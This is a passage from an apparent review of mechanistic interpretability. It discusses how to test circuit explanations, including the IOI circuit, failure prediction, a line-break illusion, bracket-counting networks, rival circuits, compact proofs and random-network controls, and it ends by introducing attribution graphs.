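| Format | Algorithm's answer | Circuit's logit difference | Network's logit difference | Faithfulness score |
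|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only John repeats | Mary | 3.12 | 3.48 | 0.90 |
| Both repeat | None | 2.72 | 2.12 | 1.29 |
| Both repeat, Mary three times | None | 3.17 | 1.23 | 2.59 |

Nainani and colleagues expected the answer "John" in the third format, because they read the algorithm as suppressing the name that occurs most often. As Wang and colleagues worded it, the algorithm leaves no name to predict. Both readings fail, since the network still preferred Mary on average. In the second format, Nainani and colleagues say that the network chose Mary about 89% of the time. A logit difference of 2.12 gives Mary the same probability over John, 1/(1 + *e*^−2.12), so the figure may describe an average preference rather than the share of prompts on which the network chose Mary. Someone who ignored the algorithm and predicted the right answer would have done better in both new formats.

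The circuit, by contrast, is more confident than the network, although the algorithm it supposedly carries out has no answer here. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers run a circuit. The IOI circuit contains connections into the duplicate token heads from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary". Running the circuit alone therefore replaces what those heads would have read from "Mary" with an average, so the only repeated name they can detect is "John", the wrong answer. This does no harm in the original templates, where "John" is the only repeated name.

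In the intact network, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". Two other S-inhibition heads attend mainly to "John" even in the intact network, which may be why the network usually still gets the answer right.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits that fit the new formats. The circuits they found kept all 26 heads and 110 connections, and added 10 connections for each extra "Mary". Their faithfulness scores were 0.77 and 0.78. So the claim about which heads matter held up well on new inputs, but the list of connections was incomplete and the algorithm was wrong. The repaired circuits now need a separate test, because the researchers chose the extra connections after seeing what the network did. They also noticed that the network does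 better when Mary's name comes first, apparently because one previous token head attends mostly to whichever name came first. A researcher could test the circuits by using this to predict the size of the order effect in a fourth format before running the network on it.

### Predicting mistakes

An explanation of how a network gets the right answer might also help predict when it will get the wrong one. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on the open model Llama 3 8B in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They started from existing explanations in the style of causal abstraction, each consisting of a simple algorithm and the known locations of its variables in the activations. For IOI, the main variable records whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence.

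Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

1. Run the network on the new prompt and record the activations that hold the variable.
2. Insert them into runs on several other prompts that the network answers correctly.
3. Count how often the output is the one that the algorithm gives for that value.

If the answer to the new prompt is the first name in it, inserting the prompt's activations into the network's run on a sentence that begins with Anna and Tom should produce "Anna", whichever name was the answer before. If such insertions usually produce the expected name, the network has computed the variable properly on the new prompt, and the method predicts that its answer will be right. Value probing, which takes less compute, trains a classifier to read the variable's value and treats an uncertain reading as a sign of a mistake.

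Huang and colleagues tested five tasks, changing the prompts for each in two ways that should not affect the answer. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for one change to each task, using the best variant of each method:

| Task | Change | Network's accuracy | Network's confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
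|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI | Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | Different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following instructions | Reworded template | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

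Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement over earlier methods of 13.84%. Its advantage was smaller or absent on unchanged prompts. The network's confidence was already a good guide on ordinary IOI sentences, scoring 0.935 against 0.999 for counterfactual simulation, and it did slightly better than counterfactual simulation on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Those questions cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and the explanation describes only their shared format.

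These results are good evidence that the variables matter on unfamiliar prompts, but the method only partly forecasts the network's behaviour. It has to run the network on each new prompt first, and then it predicts whether the answer is right rather than what the answer will be. A good match under intervention also doesn't guarantee good predictions. Some activations in early layers had a high interchange intervention accuracy but were poor predictors of mistakes, probably because the network computes them correctly whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

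### An illusion made from two characters

A prediction is more convincing when nobody would have made it without the explanation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) provides such a prediction in its study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, handles text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens and can't see the page, but it learns to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. According to the paper's explanation, the model keeps a running count of the characters in the current line, compares this with the width of earlier lines to estimate the space left, and compares that space with the length of the next word. Some of the attention heads involved in counting attend from one line break to the previous one.

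Gurnee and colleagues found that in listings of changes to computer code, these heads attended to the characters @@ instead of the previous line break. @@ is a delimiter in those listings, so it is a sensible place to start counting. It has no meaning in ordinary prose, so the explanation implies that inserting it there should draw the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupt the count.

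The test used a passage with lines of about 50 characters, where the next word, "aluminum", did not fit on the current line. Before the insertion, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Inserting @@ without changing the line's length disrupted this prediction, and the heads did attend to @@.

Gurnee and colleagues also inserted 180 other two-character sequences in the same places, to test whether any odd characters in the middle of a sentence would have the same effect. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code or used as delimiters, and sequences that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more. The illusion also worked when the model was asked directly which of two lines was shorter.

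This is a much stronger result than predicting a right answer, because the explanation identified an unlikely cause, the effect it should have on the output, and the heads that should produce that effect. But it did not predict the size of the effect, and the researchers found the other disruptive sequences only by trying them. The comparison with 180 alternatives also used only one passage.

### Counting or nesting

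The illusion concerns one network, whereas Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks to count how often a pattern inside a network predicts the rule that network follows on unfamiliar inputs.

The networks had to accept or reject strings of brackets. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the number of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* symbols of a string of length *n*. There are two rules that a network might learn:

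- the counting rule, which accepts a string if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*);
- the nesting rule, which also requires *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) at every *j*, so that no bracket closes before it has opened.

Li and colleagues trained the networks only on strings where the two rules agree, such as `(())`, which passes both, and `())`, which passes neither. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings like `())(`, which has equal numbers of each bracket but in the wrong order. These strings are out-of-distribution for both the networks' training and the explanation. A network that counts brackets will accept them all, and one that checks nesting will reject them all.

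The 270 networks were Transformers with one to three layers and varying numbers of heads, strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random seeds. All of them correctly classified at least 99% of held-out strings of the kind used in training, but their answers on the new strings varied widely. Sixty-six accepted every new string, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, accepted any new string that started with an opening bracket. They did not use this shortcut on strings of the kind used in training, where it would have wrongly accepted half of the strings they should reject.

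To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at the attention from the end-of-string token. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In `())(`, the running difference is 1, 0, −1, 0, so the third bracket is a violation. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its attention to the violations from its attention to everything else. They call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. They identified hierarchical heads using only strings like those in training, and predicted that networks with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule.

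The prediction was mostly right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had such a head, so checking for one would miss nearly a third of them.

The comparison with baselines is less favourable. Li and colleagues fitted several predictors on 150 networks and tested them on the other 120. They then repeated the test, holding out every network with a given depth and weight decay. AUC here is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind.

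| Predictor | AUC on randomly chosen networks | AUC on networks with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who knew only how the networks were trained would have predicted their behaviour better than someone who had studied their attention heads. Depth and weight decay strongly affect which rule a network learns, and no one-layer network learned to check nesting. Studying the heads becomes useful when the training settings are unfamiliar, because predictions based on the settings alone are then barely better than chance.

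The five statistics in the middle row, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention that goes to the last tenth of the string, have nothing to do with violations, but they predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. So the heads' predictive success is evidence that attention carries information about the rule, but only weak evidence for describing that attention as tracking violations. The description does have one advantage, which is that it suggested what to look for and in which direction, whereas the statistics needed a classifier trained on networks whose behaviour the researchers already knew.

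### The same test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger networks that turn statements into questions. In every training sentence, the first auxiliary verb was also the main one, like "does" in "My dog does like the ravens that do dance". Moving the first auxiliary to the front therefore gives the same correct question as moving the main one. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". A network that moves the main auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", and one that moves the first produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

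This time they looked in the first three layers for heads that attend to the main auxiliary just before the network writes the question. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head, and about 76% of those 59 mostly used the main auxiliary on the new sentences. Of all the networks that mostly used the main auxiliary, 85% had such a head. The AUC on held-out networks was 0.76. The networks differed essentially only in their random seeds, so nobody could have predicted the differences from the training settings.

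But the percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 networks followed the main-auxiliary rule, so predicting that rule for every network would be right 67% of the time. Predicting it only for networks with the head would be right for about 57 of the 79, or 72%, so knowing whether a network has the head improves the prediction only slightly.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

If a network uses its hierarchical heads to follow the nesting rule, disabling them should make it follow the rule less. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head in the bracket networks attend equally to all earlier tokens, so that no head could track violations.

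The result depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads, which are far more common, attend to violations only if the string's last position is a violation, and otherwise attend to the positions that aren't violations. After the ablation, networks with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less, as expected, but networks with sign-matching heads followed it more. Sign-matching heads are correlated with following the nesting rule across the population, but they apparently suppress it in the networks that have them. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects, as did replacing attention with its average.

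This finding holds only for heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified heads on strings of the training kind, as they had for the prediction, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. The two classifications differ because heads can change their behaviour. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on training-type strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones. The results therefore don't show that the heads used for the successful prediction generally work against the rule. Classifying heads on the new strings also predicts which networks follow the rule, but it misses more of those networks.

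In the question-forming networks, ablating the heads had an average effect of less than one percentage point on the new sentences, and every network still handled sentences of the training kind perfectly. As far as ablation can show, the heads in these networks predict the rule but neither support nor suppress it.

Li and colleagues don't know why a head would predict a rule that it suppresses. They suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to check nesting, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are leftovers from early in training, because weight decay tends to remove leftovers but makes these heads more common.

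### Realism and instrumentalism

Whether these heads explain anything depends on what explanations are for. In the philosophy of science, realists hold that successful theories describe real things, such as quarks. Instrumentalists hold that theories are tools for predicting observations and don't need to be true in any deeper sense. Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist. They treat a network as hierarchical because this predicts what it will do, without insisting that it contains a hierarchical mechanism.

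There are good reasons to value predictions of a network's behaviour on new inputs. People who deploy a network want to know where it will fail, and Li and colleagues compare this knowledge to the tolerances that engineers state for an instrument. Correlations are useful in other sciences too. Geneticists, for example, have linked red hair to how a person responds to painkillers. Experiments on mechanisms can also mislead. Editing a gene can activate a tumour-suppressing gene, and researchers may then unknowingly select cells in which that response is defective. Similarly, ablating an attention head may not reveal its importance, because backup components can hide it.

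A realist will answer that an explanation should also give people some control over the network, as Geiger, Harding and Icard stress. A developer who kept the sign-matching heads in order to preserve the nesting rule would be keeping heads that weaken the rule.

The realist can also ask why anyone should expect a correlation to last. We trust a falling barometer to predict a storm, even though it doesn't cause one, because we know that air pressure is connected with both. Nobody knows the corresponding connection for sign-matching heads. If these heads are a side effect of learning to check nesting, that learning would be the common cause, and researchers could look for it by following the heads through training. For now, the evidence comes from networks with similar training, and the prediction already gets worse when the settings are unfamiliar.

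Huang and colleagues' results seem to favour the realist, because activations shown to have a causal role best predicted mistakes on changed prompts. Huang and colleagues argue that only features a network uses can reliably signal its behaviour. Li and colleagues' results are a counterexample to that as a general claim. But Huang and colleagues predicted how one network would do on different prompts, while Li and colleagues predicted which of many networks would follow a rule. A correlation across many networks is harder to use on a single large language model, because nobody has trained hundreds of copies of it to look for such correlations.

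Part of the disagreement can be resolved by specifying what the explanation claims. The claim "Networks with a head like this usually follow the nesting rule" supports predictions about outputs but not about ablation, so the ablation results don't count against it. "This network follows the nesting rule by means of this head" also implies that disabling the head will make the network follow the rule less reliably. That implication is false for sign-matching heads, no matter how accurate the predictions about outputs are. Only the second claim is a circuit explanation in the usual sense, because it describes how a particular network works.

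Researchers could therefore require an explanation to get both kinds of inference right. Gurnee and colleagues' account comes close to meeting this standard. They predicted the illusion, and they also changed whether the model broke the line by replacing the part of the activations that holds the character count with its typical value for a different count. The three-step IOI algorithm does less well. Interventions on the template sentences support it, but it predicts poorly when both names repeat.

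Requiring both kinds of inference for every purpose would rule out warning signs that work. Someone who only wants to flag networks that may fail doesn't need to know whether the sign is a cause. But anyone who claims to describe a mechanism should test both kinds of inference, and should run the interventions on the new inputs too. In the bracket networks, the ablation lowered accuracy on strings like those in training by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on those strings were only weakly correlated with its effects on the new ones (0.24). A researcher who had tested only the familiar strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered.

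## Rival explanations and passes by chance

Two explanations can describe different mechanisms and still both predict a network's outputs and the effects of interventions. Tests that both explanations pass give no reason to prefer either. The tests may also be so easy that an explanation of a network with random weights would pass them.

### Several circuits for one network

Researchers rarely know how many rivals a circuit has, because they normally stop searching once they have found one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore used networks small enough to check every candidate. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, and tried two strategies: finding a circuit and then working out what it computes, and starting from an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

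Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network under interventions, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it. Makou and colleagues, who summarise these experiments, report that the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the network's size.

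A network with four hidden units is enough to show how this happens. Its inputs *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, and it should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

*h*₁ = max(*x* − *y*, 0)

*h*₂ = max(*y* − *x*, 0)

*h*₃ = min(*x* + *y*, 1)

*h*₄ = max(*x* + *y* − 1, 0)

output = 1 if *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ − *h*₄ > 0.5, and otherwise 0

One explanation is that the network uses *h*₁ and *h*₂ to check whether either input is larger than the other. Another is that it uses *h*₃ and *h*₄ to check whether at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Each pair of units gives the right output on all four inputs when the other pair is set to 0. Of the 16 ways to choose which units to keep and which to set to 0, six give the right output on every input.

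Interventions distinguish these circuits. Suppose a researcher sets one unit at a time to 0 or 1 on each of the four inputs, which makes 32 cases. A circuit implies that changing a unit outside it has no effect.

| Units in the circuit | Correct on ordinary inputs | Correct under interventions |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ | 4 of 4 | 28 of 32 |
| *h*₃ and *h*₄ | 4 of 4 | 24 of 32 |
| All four | 4 of 4 | 32 of 32 |

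For example, when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, the first circuit implies that setting *h*₁ to 0 will change the output to 0. The network still outputs 1, because *h*₃ is active. The interventions favour the first circuit over the second, but they also show that both are incomplete. A researcher who had considered only those two might have accepted the first.

New inputs can also distinguish between the two explanations. If *x* is 0 and *y* is 3, the network and the first circuit output 1, while the second circuit outputs 0. But this counts against the second explanation only if its proponents meant it to cover numbers other than 0 and 1.

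### Circuits that differ only in detail

Some explanations that appear to be rivals hardly differ. Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which a model sees five tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens and the first five again, and has to predict the target. They drew the tokens from four bands, by how common they were in the models' training text, and added a condition that mixed the bands. Three searches for each condition in each model produced 75 circuits.

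The searches found quite different circuits. In the largest model, the circuits from three searches using tokens from the same band shared only 21–27% of the connections. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less, which might suggest that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence of this. A circuit from one search worked about as well on data from another search in the same band as on its own. Connections that appeared for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. When the researchers replaced activations on one band's text with activations from another's, all but the smallest model gave the answer that matched the inserted activations at least 94% of the time.

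A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, in which the first token determines whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation had already confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. In those six, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for circuits found by repeated searches on the same rule.

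The study concludes that the search picks one circuit from a set of interchangeable ones. All the circuits in such a set may support the same inferences about copying, but none supports the claim that the network needs exactly the connections it contains. Repeating the search helps identify the less arbitrary connections. In all but the smallest model, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The study didn't look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so the bands could still differ in those ways.

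### A dispute about group composition

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two published explanations that conflict. Both concern networks that had learned to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations that one can carry out in sequence and undo, such as the ways of shuffling some cards. Given two operations, the network outputs the single operation that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained this with representation theory, and Stander and colleagues (2024) with cosets. Wu and colleagues (2024) pointed out that both explanations appeared valid, although they proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

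Three cards are enough to see the difference. There are six ways to shuffle them. In representation theory, which uses "representation" in yet another sense, mathematicians assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. Each shuffle *a* can have a 2 × 2 matrix *ρ*(*a*) that rotates or reflects an equilateral triangle, moving its corners as the shuffle moves the cards. To combine *a* and then *b*, a network could score each possible answer *g* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

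*ρ*(*b*)*ρ*(*a*)*ρ*(*g*)⁻¹

The trace is 2 for the right answer and −1 or 0 for the others.

A coset, in this example, is a set of shuffles that all send the card in a given position to the same position. Two of the six shuffles send the first card to the third position, for instance. A network could look up where *a* sends the first card and where *b* sends a card from that position, then do the same for the second card, which leaves only one position for the third.

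The two mechanisms are different, but they can produce the same activations. Let *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ be arrows of length 1 from the triangle's centre to its corners. A unit that is 1 when *a* sends the first card to position *k*, and 0 otherwise, has the value

1/3 + 2/3 × (*v*ₖ · *ρ*(*a*)*v*₁)

because the product in brackets is 1 when *a* sends the card there and −1/2 when it doesn't. The unit tests for a coset, but its activation is also a simple function of the matrix. A researcher who finds that the activations fit the matrices therefore has evidence for both explanations.

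The explanations still lead to different predictions, which researchers can test on a trained network. If a unit tests for a coset, its activation should be the same for both shuffles that send the first card to the third position, so swapping those activations should change nothing. A unit that holds some other combination of the matrix's entries could have a different value for each of the six shuffles.

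### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues evaluated explanations with compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues (2024) also studied. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network over a given distribution of inputs. A good explanation lets the program guarantee a high accuracy with little computation. Because the guarantee is for the worst case, the program can rely only on claims it has checked against the weights. A false explanation therefore leads to a guarantee that is valid but weak.

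The network from the causal abstraction example, which adds three numbers from 0 to 9, shows how an explanation saves work. It outputs the sum of its two units, *A* and *B*. Without an explanation, proving that the network always adds correctly requires running it on all 1,000 inputs.

| What the proof uses | Cases to check | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1,000 | 100% |
| Only the sum of the first two numbers matters, not the numbers themselves | 190 | 100% |
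| *A* holds that sum and *B* holds the third number | 19 | 64% |
| *A* holds that sum up to 10, and *B* holds any excess plus the third number | 19 | 100% |

The second row has 190 cases because there are 19 possible sums and 10 possible third numbers. The last two explanations also state how the third number contributes to the total. The program can confirm this once from the weights, which leaves only the 19 sums to check. The explanation in the third row is wrong whenever the sum is more than 10, so the program can guarantee a correct answer only on the other 64% of inputs. The last explanation is just as quick to check and covers every input.

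The first row corresponds to offering a copy of the network as its own explanation. Because the copy saves no work, researchers have a reason to reject it regardless of what any particular reader understands.

Compact proofs can also expose an omission that a faithfulness score misses. In the network with four hidden units, *h*₁ and *h*₂ give perfect accuracy when the other two are set to 0. But a proof about the intact network must account for all four units. An explanation that covers only *h*₁ and *h*₂ doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy, because it doesn't rule out that the other two units reverse every answer.

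According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Gross and colleagues showed that faithful mechanistic explanations lead to higher guarantees of accuracy and shorter proofs. Researchers can therefore compare the matrix and coset explanations by the guarantees and proof lengths that each yields. Two rivals could still do equally well on these measures, and a guarantee of accuracy does little to explain why a network makes its mistakes. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger networks, where features overlap in superposition.

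### Findings in a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested very many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 1,000 useless measurements has a 5% chance of passing a test, about 50 will pass.

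*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a result a "dead salmon" when a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its first example is BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random ones. On 300 film reviews, some of the model's activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

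Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but not the harder cases, in which a result is well above chance yet no better than the same method achieves on a random network. In an extreme example, the unrestricted maps found an algorithm for identifying indirect objects in untrained models.

The proposed control is to repeat the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If there are *n* copies and *m* of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

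*p* = (1 + *m*) / (1 + *n*)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each.

| What the probe predicts | Trained network | Result against random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer is distinguishable from them |
| A word's part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers do better |
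| The location of a named place | Pythia-160M | The final layers do better |

All three would have looked like successes if compared only with guessing. The last test randomised only the layers after the embeddings (the vectors the network first assigns to tokens). The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% was still readable after the random layers. The trained layers added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

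Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that these autoencoders can extract apparently interpretable features from untrained transformers. A high score for a feature label is therefore not evidence that the network learned the feature.

Such features do partly reflect the data. A transformer with random weights still gives the token "bridge" its own vector, and random layers won't necessarily destroy the information about which token it was. A sparse autoencoder may then find a direction that activates on "bridge" and little else. The label "the word 'bridge'" faithfully describes when that feature activates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar point about parts of speech, which can often be read from the tokens alone. A layer that does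 no better than a random one may still contain that information.

The result is more damaging to claims about learning or computation. The claim "this network has learned a concept of bridges" implies that training made a difference, and a label that scores as well on a random network as on the trained one doesn't support that. To test the claim, researchers have to measure how much the trained network adds to what was already in its input.

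They also have to choose a suitable control. Randomising every weight shows whether training made any difference, while randomising the layers but keeping the trained embeddings shows whether training the later layers did. Other options in the paper are to randomise one block of layers, shuffle the labels that a probe learns from, or use a partly trained copy. Many of these controls take little compute, even for large models.

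However, we can't use a random control to choose between rival explanations, because the matrix and coset explanations might both fit a trained network far better than they fit a random one.

### When rivals are equally faithful

If an explanation is faithful when the inferences it licenses are true, then two explanations that license the same inferences are equally faithful. Choosing between them is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Having more than one explanation in this sense is harmless, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows for it by calling a task identifiable if its best explanation is unique apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore.

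Few of the rivals above are harmless in this way. The two small circuits for the four-unit network support the same inferences about ordinary outputs, so they are equally faithful within that scope, but they predict different results when someone changes *h*₁. Makou and colleagues' circuits give the same account of copying but differ on which connections matter. Researchers therefore have to fix the scope before they can call two explanations equally faithful, and they can't assume the two will remain so under a wider scope.

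Two explanations with equal scores can also support different inferences. In the earlier example of a network with two copies of its input, *A* and *B*, either copy alone is a perfect circuit on ordinary inputs. If researchers also force each copy to 1, equally often, the two circuits have the same average error but err on different interventions. Only one of them correctly predicts the effect of forcing *A* to 1.

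When rival explanations predict different results for an experiment that researchers can run, they can run it to decide between them. Finding such an experiment is difficult. In the examples with two or four units, it is clear which interventions will distinguish the circuits, but in a large network, a backup component may matter only in contexts that nobody has identified.

Until then, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. For the network with two copies, a researcher who had tested only ordinary inputs would report that either copy is sufficient. This is less satisfying than naming a single circuit, but everything that follows from it is true. People who think a network really implements one particular algorithm have just as much reason to accept this advice, because evidence that fits two algorithms can't show which one the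 network implements.

### Choosing by explanatory virtues

Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler or more general one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability researchers should do this systematically. They collect "explanatory virtues", properties that they take to be reliable signs of truth, from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They consider these three the most important for choosing between explanations:

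- simplicity, which one can measure by the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it;
- fruitfulness, which is success on data that nobody had when they proposed the explanation;
- being hard to vary, which means that no small change would make the explanation fit better without making it more complicated.

The last idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it with a score for an explanation *E*,

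log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where the first term measures fit and *k*(*E*) measures complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers the score.

They also rate existing methods. Circuit explanations do well on testability and on describing causes, but poorly on unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time without examining how it relates to others. Explanations from sparse autoencoders are too easy to vary, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary or let more features be active without clear justification, and some features have little effect on the network's output. Compact proofs do best, since they reward accuracy and simplicity together.

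Some of this advice is useful, since requiring an explanation to cover several tasks with the same parts would rule out many circuits that fit only one task by accident. But researchers can't always use the virtues to choose between rivals. In the network with two copies, exchanging *A* and *B* leaves everything the same, so simplicity, or any other virtue that treats the copies alike, gives no reason to prefer one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds, citing Méloux and colleagues, that many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers require both a good faithfulness score and minimality.

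The virtues can also favor the wrong explanation. Suppose *k*(*E*) is the number of units in a circuit for the four-unit network, and the data are the network's ordinary outputs. Both two-unit circuits fit perfectly. Removing or replacing either unit spoils the fit, and adding one only increases the complexity, so both circuits are hard to vary. The full circuit isn't hard to vary, because removing *h*₁ loses no accuracy. Simplicity and being hard to vary therefore both count against the only explanation that is correct about every intervention.

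The ranking reverses once the data include the 32 interventions. Both small circuits now make false predictions, and removing any unit from the full circuit spoils its fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reasonably say that the full circuit is more fruitful, since it succeeds on new data. But in that case the new experiments decided the matter, and preferring simplicity led to the wrong choice until researchers had run them.

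Simplicity is probably not a reliable sign that an explanation of a trained network is true. Training rewards a network for its outputs and doesn't necessarily remove a second mechanism that does the same job as the first. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads, and the simpler 13-head circuit is an inaccurate explanation of the network because it leaves them out.

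## How much simplification a faithful explanation allows

Any explanation a person can use simplifies the network. The 26-head IOI circuit, for example, leaves things out, including every MLP, but it can still be right about which heads copy the name. Whether a simplification makes an explanation less faithful depends on which inferences it affects.

An omission reduces the number of conclusions users can draw from an explanation, but the remaining conclusions still hold unless users assume that the missing part doesn't matter. An approximation supports conclusions that are true within some margin but not exactly. A distortion describes something the network doesn't have, such as a step it never takes, and conclusions that depend on it are generally false.

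The key that the DEKI account requires can correct a known distortion. For example, the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the network's logit difference, so a user can divide the circuit's logit difference by 0.87 to estimate the network's. This works for the average over the template sentences but not for a single sentence, where the error may be much larger or in the other direction.

Another option is to accept that an explanation is only partly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Levy's (2015) proposal that users treat what they imagine when using a model as partially true of its target. This works for omissions, because users can keep the true part and ignore the rest. Levy admits that it doesn't work for idealisations that distort the target, so those still need something like a key.

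### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs simplify in all of these ways. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced them at Anthropic to show how a language model arrives at one output token on one prompt. In their first example, an 18-layer research model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". They build the graph in six steps:

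1. Train a replacement for the MLPs. They use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what the MLPs will output. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Choose a prompt and add error terms, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce on that prompt.
3. Fix the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale activations, at their values in the original model's run. One feature's direct effect on another is then its activation multiplied by a constant.
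4. Draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
5. Prune the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. The default settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the arrows.
6. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The finished graph for "DAG" has a path from each of the last three words. For example, "Digital" activates features that promote an acronym with D in the right place, and these feed into features for "DAG" as a whole.

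| Simplification | What it does | False conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Features replace the MLPs | May distort the mechanism | The network skips a step that the graph skips |
| Error terms fill the gaps | Omits the causes of whatever the features miss | The features shown are the whole cause |
| Attention stays fixed | Omits why the model attends where it does | Changing a word would not redirect attention |
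| Pruning | Omits weak influences | A feature missing from the graph has no effect |
| Grouping and labelling | Approximates what each feature responds to | Every feature in a group responds to the same text |

The graph for "DAG" shows almost no influence from the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by directing attention. If so, a reader would be wrong to conclude that it didn't matter.

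### How much the replacement captures

With error terms and fixed attention, the replacement's output is identical to the original's on the chosen prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. A better test is to run the replacement without those corrections. For the 18-layer model, the replacement using the largest transcoder then gave the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions couldn't raise the figure.

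Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from sources other than error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output.

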